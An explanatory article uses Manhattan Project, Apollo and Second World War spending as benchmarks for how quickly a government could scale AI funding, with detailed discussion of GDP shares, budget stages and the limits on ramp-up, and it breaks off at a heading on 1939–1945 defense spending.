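# Wartime and megaproject spending as benchmarks for how fast states could fund AI

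## What is being compared and how spending is measured

Wartime and megaproject benchmarks are past surges in government spending. Analysts use them to consider how large a state's AI budget could become, and how quickly, if the state came to believe that advanced AI was decisive for its security or wealth. No government has yet spent on AI at anything like a wartime scale, so the evidence comes from the few occasions when a state put one goal ahead of its ordinary budget, and from accounts of what it then managed to spend.

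Budget size affects the speed of AI progress because money buys computing power. Developers train a model by running vast numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A sudden jump in funding could bring forward runs that would otherwise wait years for the money. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered an American project with a budget of about $244 billion a year, the same share of national output that NASA received at its 1960s peak. They estimated that it could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of trend. That run would be roughly 10,000 times the size of the one behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They also estimated that about a year of that gain would come from pooling chips that separate companies already own, which needs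 no new money. They acknowledged that developers need time for experiments and trial runs before a very large run, and a bigger budget may do little to shorten these.

Private spending has since overtaken the sums in that estimate. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American investment in data centers and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), or roughly $840 billion a year. Of that, 1.3% of GDP is growth above the 2015–2022 trend. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, found that Manhattan and Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of GDP. A government program that matched either one as a share of GDP would add less than a fifth to what companies already spend. The larger unknown is the spending overhang, meaning the gap between what governments and companies spend on AI now and what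 they could quickly spend if the payoff looked large enough. The wartime cases are the main evidence for the size of that gap.

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1946. Apollo was the NASA program that landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. In the Second World War, the United States converted its civilian economy to arms production within a few years, on a scale it has not approached since. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States rearmed for that war and for a long standoff with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had a heavy defense burden (military spending as a share of national output) for decades while nominally at peace, though Western analysts never agreed on how heavy it was. Smaller benchmarks since 2020 include vaccines, artillery shells and German rearmament.

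### GDP share

GDP is the market value of everything an economy produces in a given period. A program's GDP share is its spending in one year divided by GDP that year, so a program that spends $20 billion in a year in a $1 trillion economy has a share of 2%. Older sources often use gross national product (GNP), which counts what a country's residents and their property produce anywhere in the world. For the large economies considered here, GNP and GDP are close.

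The usual alternative is to convert old dollars into today's prices. This works well for everyday goods, but it is a poor measure of how much a country was willing to give up for a war. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010) puts the whole War of 1812 at about $1.6 billion in 2011 prices, less than half the $3.5 billion cost of one modern destroyer. But the American economy was then less than 1/1,400th of its 2010 size. In 1813, at the peak of the fighting, the war consumed more than 2% of national output, and the same share of the 2010 economy would have been more than $300 billion.

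Economists call what is given up to fund a project its opportunity cost. Officer and Williamson, in *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, recommend using the share of GDP to judge how much a project mattered to society as a whole. They use the example of the Empire State Building, which cost about $41 million in 1931. Adjusted with a price index for all goods and services in the economy, that is about $507 million in 2011 dollars. A building that took the same share of the 2011 economy would have cost about $8.1 billion, sixteen times the price-adjusted figure.

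GDP share also has weaknesses as a measure. It does not show what the money buys, so counting chips or power plants requires dollar figures and current prices. When a war economy is growing fast, real purchases rise faster than their share of GDP. A country can also spend on imports. Furman assumes that imports account for three-quarters of the extra American spending on data centers, an option mostly unavailable to a country arming for a world war.

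### From a vote to a delivered weapon

"Spending" can refer to several sums, which rarely peak at the same time. The Congressional Budget Office, which supplies Congress with budget estimates, distinguishes three of them. Budget authority is a legislature's legal permission to commit money, usually granted through an appropriation. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract. An outlay is money the government has paid out, often years after the appropriation.

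Suppose that Congress, alarmed by some event, votes $10 billion for armored vehicles. All $10 billion counts as budget authority in the first year, before anyone has cut a sheet of steel. The army then has to write specifications, compare bids and negotiate, so it signs only $3 billion of contracts in the first year and $6 billion in the second. (It can't wait forever: permission to sign typically lapses after one or several years.) The contractors find floor space, order machine tools and train welders. The Treasury pays them in installments as the work advances, and those payments are largest in the third year. Most of the vehicles reach the army later still. With invented figures, in billions of dollars, the order might run like this:

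| Year | Budget authority | Obligations | Outlays | Value of vehicles delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every column adds up to $10 billion, and each one peaks a year after the column to its left. If the economy produces a steady $1 trillion a year, the order peaks at 1% of GDP when measured by appropriations and 0.45% when measured by outlays. The surge also appears two years earlier in appropriations than in outlays. The size of the gap depends on the spend-out rate, the fraction of an appropriation that becomes outlays in each following year, which is high for soldiers' pay and low for warships.

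Even careful sources mix the stages. The Congressional Research Service counts outlays for the older conflicts in its table of American wars, but budget authority for Iraq and Afghanistan. It discloses the change in a note, which people who quote single figures from the table usually omit.

### Peak year, ramp time and growth

A program's peak year is the year its outlays were highest as a share of GDP. A peak in appropriations, contracts or deliveries needs a separate label. The galvanizing shock is the event that made a state decide to spend, such as Pearl Harbor or the invasion of South Korea. Ramp time is the number of years from that shock to the peak year.

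Choosing the start and end of a spending ramp takes judgment. Apollo's funding peaked in fiscal year 1966, five years after Yuri Gagarin's flight prompted Congress to pay for a Moon landing but nine years after Sputnik, the first satellite, set off the space race. For the Second World War, sources disagree about the peak. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) shows defense above 40% of GDP in both 1943 and 1944, while the Congressional Research Service puts the peak at 37.5%, in 1945. Subtracting the year of Pearl Harbor (December 1941) from these peak years gives a ramp time of two to four years.

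Part of that disagreement comes from the difference between fiscal and calendar years. American budget records follow fiscal years, which now begin on October 1 but until the mid-1970s began on July 1. Fiscal 1945 therefore began in July 1944, and half of it fell in calendar 1944. Confusing the two can shift spending by six months, a sizable error for surges that lasted only two or three years.

Once a start, a peak and a number of years are fixed, the average annual growth rate follows:

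growth = (peak ÷ start)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

If a defense budget rises from 2% of GDP to 16% in three years, its share of GDP grows eightfold. The cube root of eight is two, so the share doubles each year, a growth rate of 100%. If the same rise took six years, the annual rate would be about 41%.

The growth rate is very sensitive to the starting share. If the same three-year climb started at 0.2% of GDP instead of 2% and ended at the same share, the rate would be more than 300% a year instead of 100%. For a program that starts from almost nothing, as the Manhattan Project did, the growth rate is close to meaningless, and the peak share and ramp time are better guides. The rate also measures growth in the share of GDP, not in dollars spent. If GDP in current dollars grows by 10% a year while the share doubles each year, dollar spending rises by 120% a year.

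### Two errors in the published comparisons

Spending on the Manhattan Project was 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, according to Stine. A blog post by the investor Tunguz, which ranks AI against earlier American projects by peak single-year spending, gives 0.9%. It lists the bomb at $36 billion in 2025 dollars, or about $2 billion in 1945 dollars, which is roughly the cost of the entire project. Stine gives a total of $2.2 billion for the five fiscal years from 1942 to 1946, an average of about $440 million a year. Dividing the total by the output of 1945 alone, about $228 billion, gives 0.9% or a little more, about double the true peak.

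Dividing by the GDP of a later, richer economy can distort the comparison in the other direction. The St. Louis Fed adds up all American defense spending from 1940 to 1945, converts it into 2019 dollars and gets a little over $5 trillion, about a quarter of 2018 GDP. The calculation is correct, but on its own the figure of a quarter of GDP greatly understates the burden of a war that took more than 40% of output in each of two successive years.

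Another mistake is to attribute an agency's whole budget to one program. Berg and Ho stated that their figure of 0.8% of GDP was for NASA at the height of Apollo. A few months later, a newsletter from Epoch AI (2025), the research institute that had published their article, listed it as "Apollo Program (0.8%)", twice what Stine found for Apollo itself. Either number can serve as a benchmark if the AI budget being compared is equally broad. A single crash program to train a frontier model is comparable in scope to Apollo, while a government's entire spending on AI, from weather forecasting to tax software, is closer to NASA's whole budget.

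For 1952, during the Korean War, the Congressional Research Service puts the cost of the war at 4.2% of GDP and the cost of all American defense at 13.2%. The smaller figure estimates what the Pentagon spent above a trend line drawn from the three years before the war to the three years after it. That method leaves out much of the buildup, because the United States was also arming for Europe and elsewhere and kept those forces after the fighting ended. The larger figure includes troops and bases that the country was already paying for before the war. Neither figure measures the surge, meaning the rise in total defense spending from its prewar level to its peak.

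### Willing, able, delivered

Even a correctly measured peak does not show why spending stopped rising. The government may not have wanted to spend more, because it had secured its goal or voters wanted the money used for other things. It may have wanted to spend more but been unable to raise the money through taxes, borrowing or controls on private consumption. Or it may have had the money, but the economy could not absorb it any faster, which is economists' term for turning money into labor, materials and finished goods. Spending stops at the lowest of these three limits. The peak therefore shows only that the other two were at least that high.

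People read too much into the Manhattan Project's 0.4%. It was the cost of a bomb at the pace the engineers could build one, not the most that Roosevelt or Congress would have paid. Stine recounts that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check for a project they knew almost nothing about. The early estimate had been about $148 million, and the final bill was about fifteen times that. The 0.4% is also very weak evidence of how much more the wartime economy could have supplied.

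Work on AI budgets often assumes some of these ceilings away to study another. Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, and ask whether enough chips and electricity would be available. The project they consider would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average draw, and they conclude that a determined government could obtain it. Their finding is about delivery and gives no reason to expect that a legislature would approve the money. A forecaster who applies the Second World War's 40% to AI makes a much bigger assumption, because spending reached that level only when all three ceilings were high at once. The public tolerated rationing, the Treasury sold billions of dollars in war bonds, and factories could hire from the millions of workers the Depression had left unemployed.

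## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

In December 1942 the Manhattan Project spent less than $1 million. In August 1944, its most expensive month, it spent $111 million. Both figures come from a monthly table in *The New World*, the official history by Hewlett and Anderson. Stan Norris, who wrote a biography of the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, copied the table into a comment beneath *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, by Wellerstein (2013). Dividing each calendar year's total by GDP in the same year gives these shares:

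| Year | Spending ($ million) | GDP ($ billion, approximate) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 16 | 166 | 0.01% |
| 1943 | 345 | 203 | 0.17% |
| 1944 | 939 | 225 | 0.42% |
| 1945 | 610 | 228 | 0.27% |
| 1946 | 281 | 228 | 0.12% |

Nearly all of the 1942 figure is a single $15 million entry for August, with a note about a transfer to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that ran the bomb research before the Army took over. Spending in the other four months of that year was $1.1 million.

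The table matches Stine's total of $2.2 billion and her peak of 0.4% of GDP. Her other measure, a peak of 1% of federal outlays, also fits 1944, when the government spent a little over $90 billion. A note in her report gives 1946 as the peak year, but this must be a slip, because neither percentage fits 1946. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit*, also has 1944 as the most expensive year. Grouping the months by fiscal year moves the peak to fiscal 1945, at $857 million or about 0.38% of GDP. Spending in August 1944 alone was about 0.6% of GDP at an annual rate. But it was below $75 million in both July and September, so the August spike may reflect the timing of bills more than the pace of work.

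The early estimate of $148 million covered only 1942 to 1944, so comparing it with the final five-year cost somewhat exaggerates the overrun. The project spent $1.3 billion over those three years, about nine times the estimate.

### When the ramp began

The ramp time depends heavily on which event counts as the start.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the peak month, August 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' first warnings of a German bomb | 1939 | About 5 years |
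| Roosevelt orders faster research | October 1941 | 2 years 10 months |
| Pearl Harbor | December 1941 | 2 years 8 months |
| Roosevelt's tentative approval of a bomb | January 1942 | 2 years 7 months |
| Roosevelt's final approval | December 1942 | 1 year 8 months |

By calendar year, the peak came five years after the 1939 warnings, three after Pearl Harbor and two after either approval. Whole years are a crude measure for a surge this short, because Pearl Harbor and the tentative approval were only weeks apart but their counts differ by a year.

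The warnings of 1939 led to research but not to large sums. On October 9, 1941, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, to move as fast as possible without going beyond research and development, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Bush was to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. The sums were still small after Pearl Harbor: on December 18, 1941, the committee in charge of uranium work gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue his experiments on separating uranium with magnets, according to the Nuclear Museum.

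Pearl Harbor is the most natural starting point for comparing the project with other wartime surges, but using it overstates the attack's effect, since Roosevelt had already told Bush to hurry. The final approval in December 1942 is a better starting point for measuring how fast the country could build once it had decided to. Monthly spending rose about 125-fold over the next twenty months. The five-year figure includes a long period when the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and it is unclear how far more money could have shortened that period, a problem AI forecasters also face.

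### Paying for several routes at once

Most of the money went into factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the costs of each site through the end of 1945, split into "plant" and "operations". The split comes from Hewlett and Anderson, who did not define the two terms. Wellerstein guesses that plant covers construction and other one-off purchases, and that operations covers day-to-day running.

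| Site or activity | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Plant as a share of the site's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all facilities | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Oak Ridge: gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| Oak Ridge: electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| Oak Ridge: thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
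| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% | 60% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4% of the project's spending. Together, Los Alamos and the separate budget line for research and development made up less than 8%. About 80% went to making the explosive material, which was scarce and extremely hard to produce.

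The project had two candidate materials for the bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier, so the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass. The gaseous diffusion plant pumped a uranium gas through a series of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules got through slightly more often. In the electromagnetic plant, magnets bent beams of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curved more sharply. The reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium from uranium-238.

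In 1942 nobody knew which method of making the explosive would work on an industrial scale, and the report that Roosevelt approved that June listed four possible ones. Groves recalls narrowing the methods of separating uranium to two for practical reasons, in a passage of his memoir reproduced in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025). The project later added a third, much smaller plant that used thermal diffusion. The Hanford reactors also needed a material to slow down neutrons so that the chain reaction could sustain itself. The project used graphite, but it also spent $27 million on plants to make heavy water in case graphite worked poorly.

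Hedging was expensive because the project took several methods past the laboratory to full-size factories before it knew which would succeed. Normally, its managers would have built a small pilot plant for each method and then paid for a large version of the best one. They skipped the pilot stage to save time, and Atomic Archive describes the result as repeated shutdowns and constant troubleshooting in the production plants. The three uranium plants cost $1.0 billion, more than half of the total, and by the end of the war they had supplied the material for one bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima. Hanford cost $390 million and supplied the plutonium for the test in New Mexico and for the Nagasaki bomb. In hindsight, building Hanford alone would have cost far less, but a planner who picked one route in 1942 could just as easily have picked one that failed.

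Brookings divides the cost through August 1945, about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, by the four bombs and devices made by then, for an average of $5 billion each. That average is a poor guide to the cost of another bomb, because nearly three-quarters of the spending went to building plants that could keep producing after the war.

### Going to the front of the queue

In 1942, money was not enough to get a pump or a generator, because the armed forces wanted more of nearly everything than American factories could make. The government used priority ratings to decide which orders came first. Each war program had a rating, which went on its purchase orders, and manufacturers had to schedule those orders accordingly. The Manhattan District, the Army unit that ran the project, described how it used this system in its official history (1947).

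The project's general priority rating was unremarkable for most of the war. It was AA-3 in July 1942 and AA-2X from March 1943, and it reached AA-1 only in July 1944, a month before spending peaked. Officials kept it level with other war construction to avoid drawing attention to the project. In September 1942 the Manhattan District gained a more valuable privilege, the power to put the top rating, AAA, on individual orders that a lower rating could not secure. In 1943 the War Production Board, the agency that controlled wartime industry, also let the district buy machine tools and other capital equipment without the usual advance review. If an order was still delayed, the board could instruct a factory to move it forward or to divert goods from another program. It issued hundreds of these instructions for the district.

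The project got its steel, copper and aluminum through a separate system, in which each agency forecast its needs every quarter and received a share of the supply. The district's forecasts were often inaccurate because its engineers were still working out what they were building, but it received allotments anyway. Copper was so scarce that the project borrowed silver from the Treasury to replace it in electrical equipment. Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper but is normally far too expensive for this use. The project's accounts do not count the silver's value as spending because it was a loan.

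Priority ratings gradually lost value as the war went on, and the district's history presents the successive increases in the project's rating partly as a way of keeping up with this inflation. Because the project took only 0.4% of output, it could go to the front of most queues without doing much harm to the rest of the war effort. Giving the same priority to a program that took a tenth of output would have displaced a large part of that effort. The Manhattan Project's speed is therefore weak evidence about how fast a much larger program could grow, even with the same political support.

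### Hiring half a million people

The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to personnel records Wellerstein examined. That was about 0.2% of the American labor force, roughly half the project's share of GDP. The count covers the project's own contractors but not workers at other companies who made equipment for it.

Keeping the sites staffed was much harder than the peak figure suggests. The project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and more than 560,000 people had left by then. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month. At that rate, a site would need to hire about 24,000 replacements to keep 10,000 workers for a year. Three Hanford workers resigned for every one dismissed, most commonly because of illness. Others complained about working conditions or found jobs elsewhere, which was easy in a war economy. At Oak Ridge, monthly turnover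 was 17% among construction workers but only 6.6% among plant operators. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the bomb before the end of the war, or roughly one American in 250 over the life of the project.

### Hiding the money

Congress funded the project without a public debate, and most members voted for it without knowing that it existed. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the money came from appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and from a broad fund that he supervised, "Expediting Production". War Department officials had secretly met members of the House subcommittee on military appropriations and told them in general terms that the project was the reason for some of the large requests.

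Groves later wrote that congressional leaders were completely in the dark when they gave their "blank check" in February 1944. Patterson's memorandum suggests that this is slightly overstated, since a few members knew that a large secret project existed, although they could not judge whether it was worth the cost. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how the leadership got $800 million through Congress in 1944 with only seven or eight lawmakers aware of it. The secret nearly got out when one of them told a reporter. House Speaker Sam Rayburn took the reporter aside and appealed to his patriotism to keep it out of print.

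The war budget was large enough to hide the project's spending under vague headings. Monthly figures in FRED's *Federal Budget Expenditures, Total for United States* add up to about $9 billion for the whole federal government in the year to June 1940. The project's 1944 spending would have been more than a tenth of that, too much to hide. By 1944 the federal budget had grown tenfold, and the project accounted for about 1% of it.

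### What the war had already paid for

The atomic bomb was cheap by the standards of the war. Brookings puts American spending on it at about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, compared with $31.5 billion on conventional bombs, mines and grenades and $64 billion on tanks. The whole war cost about $3.3 trillion.

Some of that larger sum bought things that the project needed but did not fully pay for. The Corps of Engineers already knew how to build enormous plants, which Atomic Archive gives as a reason for handing it the job. The B-29 bombers that carried the weapons came from a separate Army program. A rough calculation in the comments on Wellerstein's article on costs puts the cost of producing all the B-29s, excluding design, at about $2.5 billion, more than the entire Manhattan Project. The Brookings total for the bomb also leaves out $76 million that the Army Air Forces spent on modifying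 46 of these aircraft, training their crews and supporting their base in the Pacific. Electricity came largely from dams built by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the nation's electricity, according to records found by the physicist Cameron Reed and cited by Wellerstein, far less than the popular claim of a seventh.

Britain had much of the scientific knowledge, and its scientists did important theoretical work early in the war, but it lacked this industrial base. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) concludes that Britain did not have the resources for a full bomb program while fighting for survival. Britain reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent its scientists to the American sites. The 0.42% of GDP that the United States spent in 1944 was the extra cost of a bomb in a large economy that had already converted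 to war. A country trying to build one as quickly from a peacetime start would have had to pay for more of the supporting industry, or wait for it.

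## The Apollo program, 1961 to 1972

Apollo began in 1961 without a war economy. The United States had no rationing and no War Production Board to move orders between factories. Congress debated NASA's budget publicly every year, and by law most of the agency's work was unclassified. But the program inherited a good deal from the military. According to the *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976), the Army gave NASA its Saturn rocket project and the team of about 5,000 people under Wernher von Braun developing it.

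### From Sputnik to the Moon decision

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, six weeks after announcing it had tested an intercontinental missile. Many Americans feared their country had fallen behind in missiles as well as space. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson met 20 times that winter and called for more spending on both. President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July 1958, and the agency opened that October with 8,000 employees it took over from an older aeronautics agency.

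Large budgets took longer to arrive. NASA received $331 million for fiscal 1959 and $964 million for fiscal 1961. In fiscal 1959 and 1960, the Defense Department had more money for space than NASA, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Eisenhower's Bureau of the Budget also rejected NASA's proposals for what should follow Mercury, its first human spaceflight program.

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on April 12, 1961. President Kennedy asked NASA that month whether it could beat the Soviets to the Moon. The agency could answer quickly because it had been studying a landing since 1959, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing within the decade. He warned that it would "carry very heavy costs" and said that if the country was unwilling to bear them, it should decide that year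 not to proceed. In a budget amendment dated the next day, the administration added $549 million to the $1.24 billion it had already requested for fiscal 1962, an increase of 44%. In August Congress granted about 6% less than the new total, and it made up the difference with a supplement the following July.

The five years from Gagarin's flight are a better measure of the spending ramp than the nine years from Sputnik, because NASA's outlays in fiscal 1961 were only about 0.14% of GDP. But by April 1961 NASA already had an organization, a rocket project and a set of lunar studies. A program that started from nothing then would probably have taken longer to reach peak spending.

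### Funding by year

The table gives NASA's budget authority from the *Aeronautics and Space Report*. Outlays and Apollo's obligations come from Van Nimmen and colleagues, whose data end in 1968. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget authority | NASA outlays | Apollo obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | 146 | 10 |
| 1960 | 524 | 401 | 36 |
| 1961 | 964 | 744 | 190 |
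| 1962 | 1,825 | 1,257 | 447 |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 2,552 | 1,161 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 4,171 | 2,225 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 5,093 | 2,709 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 5,933 | 2,971 |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 5,426 | 2,878 |
| 1968 | 4,587 | 4,724 | 2,535 |
| 1969 | 3,991 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3,746 | – | – |
| 1971 | 3,311 | – | – |
| 1972 | 3,307 | – | – |
| 1973 | 3,406 | – | – |

The Apollo column covers research and development contracts, which in NASA's accounts included building the rockets and spacecraft. Nearly all the money before 1962 went to engines and the first Saturn rocket, work that began before a Moon landing was national policy.

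The best guide to the later years is Dreier's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019), which rebuilt Apollo's accounts from NASA's annual budget submissions and found direct costs of $20.6 billion between 1960 and 1973. Subtracting what NASA had committed by June 1968 leaves about $5.4 billion for the last five years, an average of $1.1 billion a year. NASA's outlays also kept falling, to $4.25 billion in 1969 and $3.75 billion in 1970, according to OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*.

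Budget authority doubled in only one of the program's first five years, fiscal 1963, and grew by between 39% and 89% in the others. Van Nimmen and colleagues slightly overstate this growth when they write that the program doubled in size in each of those years. As a share of GDP, NASA's outlays grew by about 41% a year from fiscal 1961 to fiscal 1966.

A second series of Apollo funding figures, in the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*, is still widely used and makes funding appear to grow much faster. It lists $160 million for 1962 and $617 million for 1963, far below the obligations in the table. Dreier found that $108 million of the 1962 figure was for flight tests that appear only in a budget request, and that the series lists no funding for the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although it first flew in 1961. Between 1962 and 1966, Apollo's funding grew about nineteenfold in this series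 but less than sevenfold in NASA's recorded obligations.

### Why the peak is both 0.4% and 0.8% of GDP

Stine's 0.4% is Apollo's share of GDP in fiscal 1966. Berg and Ho did not show the working behind their 0.8% for the whole of NASA, but the same year produces it. American GDP was then about $780 billion, which gives these shares:

| What is counted, fiscal 1966 | $ million | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
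| Apollo, obligations | 2,971 | 0.38% |
| NASA, budget authority | 5,175 | 0.66% |
| NASA, obligations | 5,351 | 0.69% |
| NASA, outlays | 5,933 | 0.76% |
| All federal space programs, budget authority | 6,971 | 0.89% |

NASA's outlays exceeded Apollo's obligations by just under $3 billion. About 80% of the gap comes from counting the whole agency instead of only Apollo, and the rest from counting outlays instead of obligations. For example, Congress gave NASA only $60 million for construction that year, but the agency paid builders $572 million, mostly for earlier orders.

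Stine's report also gives NASA's total funding in 1966 as $4.5 billion, but that figure covers only the research and development account and leaves out construction, salaries and other running costs. The figure of 0.38% of GDP for Apollo similarly leaves out the program's share of those costs, which added about a quarter to its direct costs over its lifetime. If the proportion was the same in 1966, Apollo's full share of GDP was a little under 0.5%.

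### What the program cost in total

The published totals differ for much the same reason. Stine used the lowest, $19.4 billion, which comes from the flawed series and includes only research and development. Dreier's corrected figure for direct costs is $20.6 billion: $9.4 billion for rockets, $8.1 billion for spacecraft and $3.1 billion for development and operations. Facilities, salaries and overhead add $5.2 billion, for a total of $25.8 billion.

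In 1973 NASA told Congress that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion. Dreier puts the total at $25.8 billion, and most of the difference comes from rockets, where Dreier counted Saturn work that predated Apollo. Dreier also gives a wider total of $28 billion, which adds the robotic lunar probes and Gemini, the program in which astronauts practiced meeting and docking in orbit. The $25.8 billion total is the most useful for comparison with other crash programs because it includes buildings and staff, which a new program would also need.

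Apollo's cost came fairly close to what Congress had been told to expect. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, a web page that draws on a book by Piers Bizony, recounts that NASA's planners first estimated $10 billion and then $13 billion. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, told Congress that it would be upwards of $20 billion. If the account is accurate, the margin for error Webb added improved the forecast more than the planners' revision did.

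### What set the pace

NASA needed places to assemble, test and launch rockets much larger than any it had flown. Congress voted about $1.8 billion for construction in fiscal 1962 to 1964, more than 70% of all the construction money NASA received in its first decade. The launch center in Florida received $898 million over the decade, and a site in Mississippi for testing rocket stages received $266 million. NASA paid out construction money more slowly than research and development money. By the end of the first year, it had paid out 47% of its 1962 research and development money and 11% of its 1962 construction money. By the end of the second year, the shares were 94% and 47%. Construction contracts peaked in fiscal 1963 at $570 million, and payments reached almost the same level three years later.

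People were easier to find, because NASA hired companies that already employed them. Its largest contractors included North American, Grumman, Boeing and Douglas, all established aircraft manufacturers. By fiscal 1962 about 90% of the agency's spending went to outside suppliers. This is how its workforce grew, counting everyone at NASA and its contractors in June of each year:

| Year | NASA staff | Contractors' staff | Total |
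|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 17,500 | 57,500 | 75,000 |
| 1963 | 29,900 | 218,400 | 248,300 |
| 1965 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 411,000 |
| 1967 | 36,200 | 272,900 | 309,100 |
| 1968 | 35,000 | 211,200 | 246,200 |

At the peak in 1965, about 0.5% of the American labor force worked for NASA directly or through a contractor, and about 69% of them worked on human spaceflight. The number of scientists and engineers at the contractors rose from 12,600 to 72,600 in four years. A country without a large aerospace industry could hardly have found so many so quickly. Even in the United States, the switch to contracting seriously overloaded NASA's managers, according to Van Nimmen and colleagues.

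Testing limited how fast NASA could move, and more money could raise that limit only slightly. Some scientists thought that astronauts might sink into the lunar surface, so NASA sent robotic probes to photograph it, map it and land on it. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, counts 21 of these missions in seven years. Crewed flight also went in steps, with contracts peaking in fiscal 1961 for Mercury, 1964 for Gemini and 1966 for Apollo. NASA overlapped these programs as far as it could, and was buying Apollo spacecraft before the first Gemini crew flew, but it could not skip a step or safely ignore a failure. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, no crew flew in an Apollo spacecraft until late 1968.

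### Why spending peaked three years before the landing

Most of Apollo's money went to design and construction, and only a small part to flights. By June 1968, before any astronaut had flown in an Apollo spacecraft, NASA had committed about three-quarters of the program's direct cost. The big facilities were finished, and the first Saturn V rockets were past the most expensive part of their development. Contractors had already cut their NASA workforce by 44% from its 1965 peak. All six landings, from July 1969 to December 1972, took place while the budget was falling.

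The Planetary Society describes this early peak as the normal cost curve of a development project, and argues that projects without enough early money leave hard problems unsolved and end up late and more expensive. It contrasts Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current program to return to the Moon, which has received a fairly steady $6 billion or so a year since 2017. The society campaigns for space exploration, and Artemis differs from Apollo in many ways besides its budget, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But Apollo's spending clearly peaked more than three years before the landing.

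### Political support

Congress began to resist well before spending peaked. In January 1963 the administration asked for $5.7 billion for fiscal 1964. Congress cut the request by $612 million, or 10.7%, after a 3% cut the year before. Webb projected that NASA would need more than $35 billion through 1970. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, Webb's rapport with key members of Congress and with Johnson, who became president that November, kept the program going.

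No later request in the decade was as large. Budget authority rose only 1.5% between fiscal 1964 and fiscal 1966, while outlays rose 42% as payments on earlier contracts came due.

It is hard to know how much further NASA could have grown with more support. Congress gave it about 95% of what presidents requested over its first ten years, but the Bureau of the Budget had already reviewed those requests, and Van Nimmen and colleagues found little data on what NASA was ready to spend. NASA's 0.76% of GDP, like the Manhattan Project's peak, may therefore be less than American industry could have supplied.

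By 1966 Johnson's domestic programs were competing for money, and the war in Vietnam was growing more expensive. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, another NASA history, says that Apollo suffered little compared with some other programs, while NASA had to postpone its post-Apollo plans. NASA's obligations partly support this. Apollo's obligations fell by 3% in fiscal 1967 and the rest of the agency's fell by 10%, though the end of Gemini accounted for nearly half of the larger drop. For fiscal 1968 Congress again cut the president's request by a tenth.

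The landing did not reverse the trend. Gawdiak and Fedor (1994) suggest in *NASA Historical Data Book* that overtaking the Soviet Union made the public less interested in new feats in space, while the Vietnam War was straining the budget. In 1969 a task force under Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a crewed mission to Mars, a lunar base, two space stations and a reusable shuttle. The government approved only the shuttle, in 1972, and in a cheaper form than NASA had wanted.

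## American mobilization for the Second World War

Defense spending exceeded 40% of American output at the height of the Second World War, while NASA's whole budget never reached 1%. The officials who ran the war economy also argued in writing about how much it could produce, which left unusually good evidence of what limited the rise in spending.

### Defense spending from 1939 to 1945

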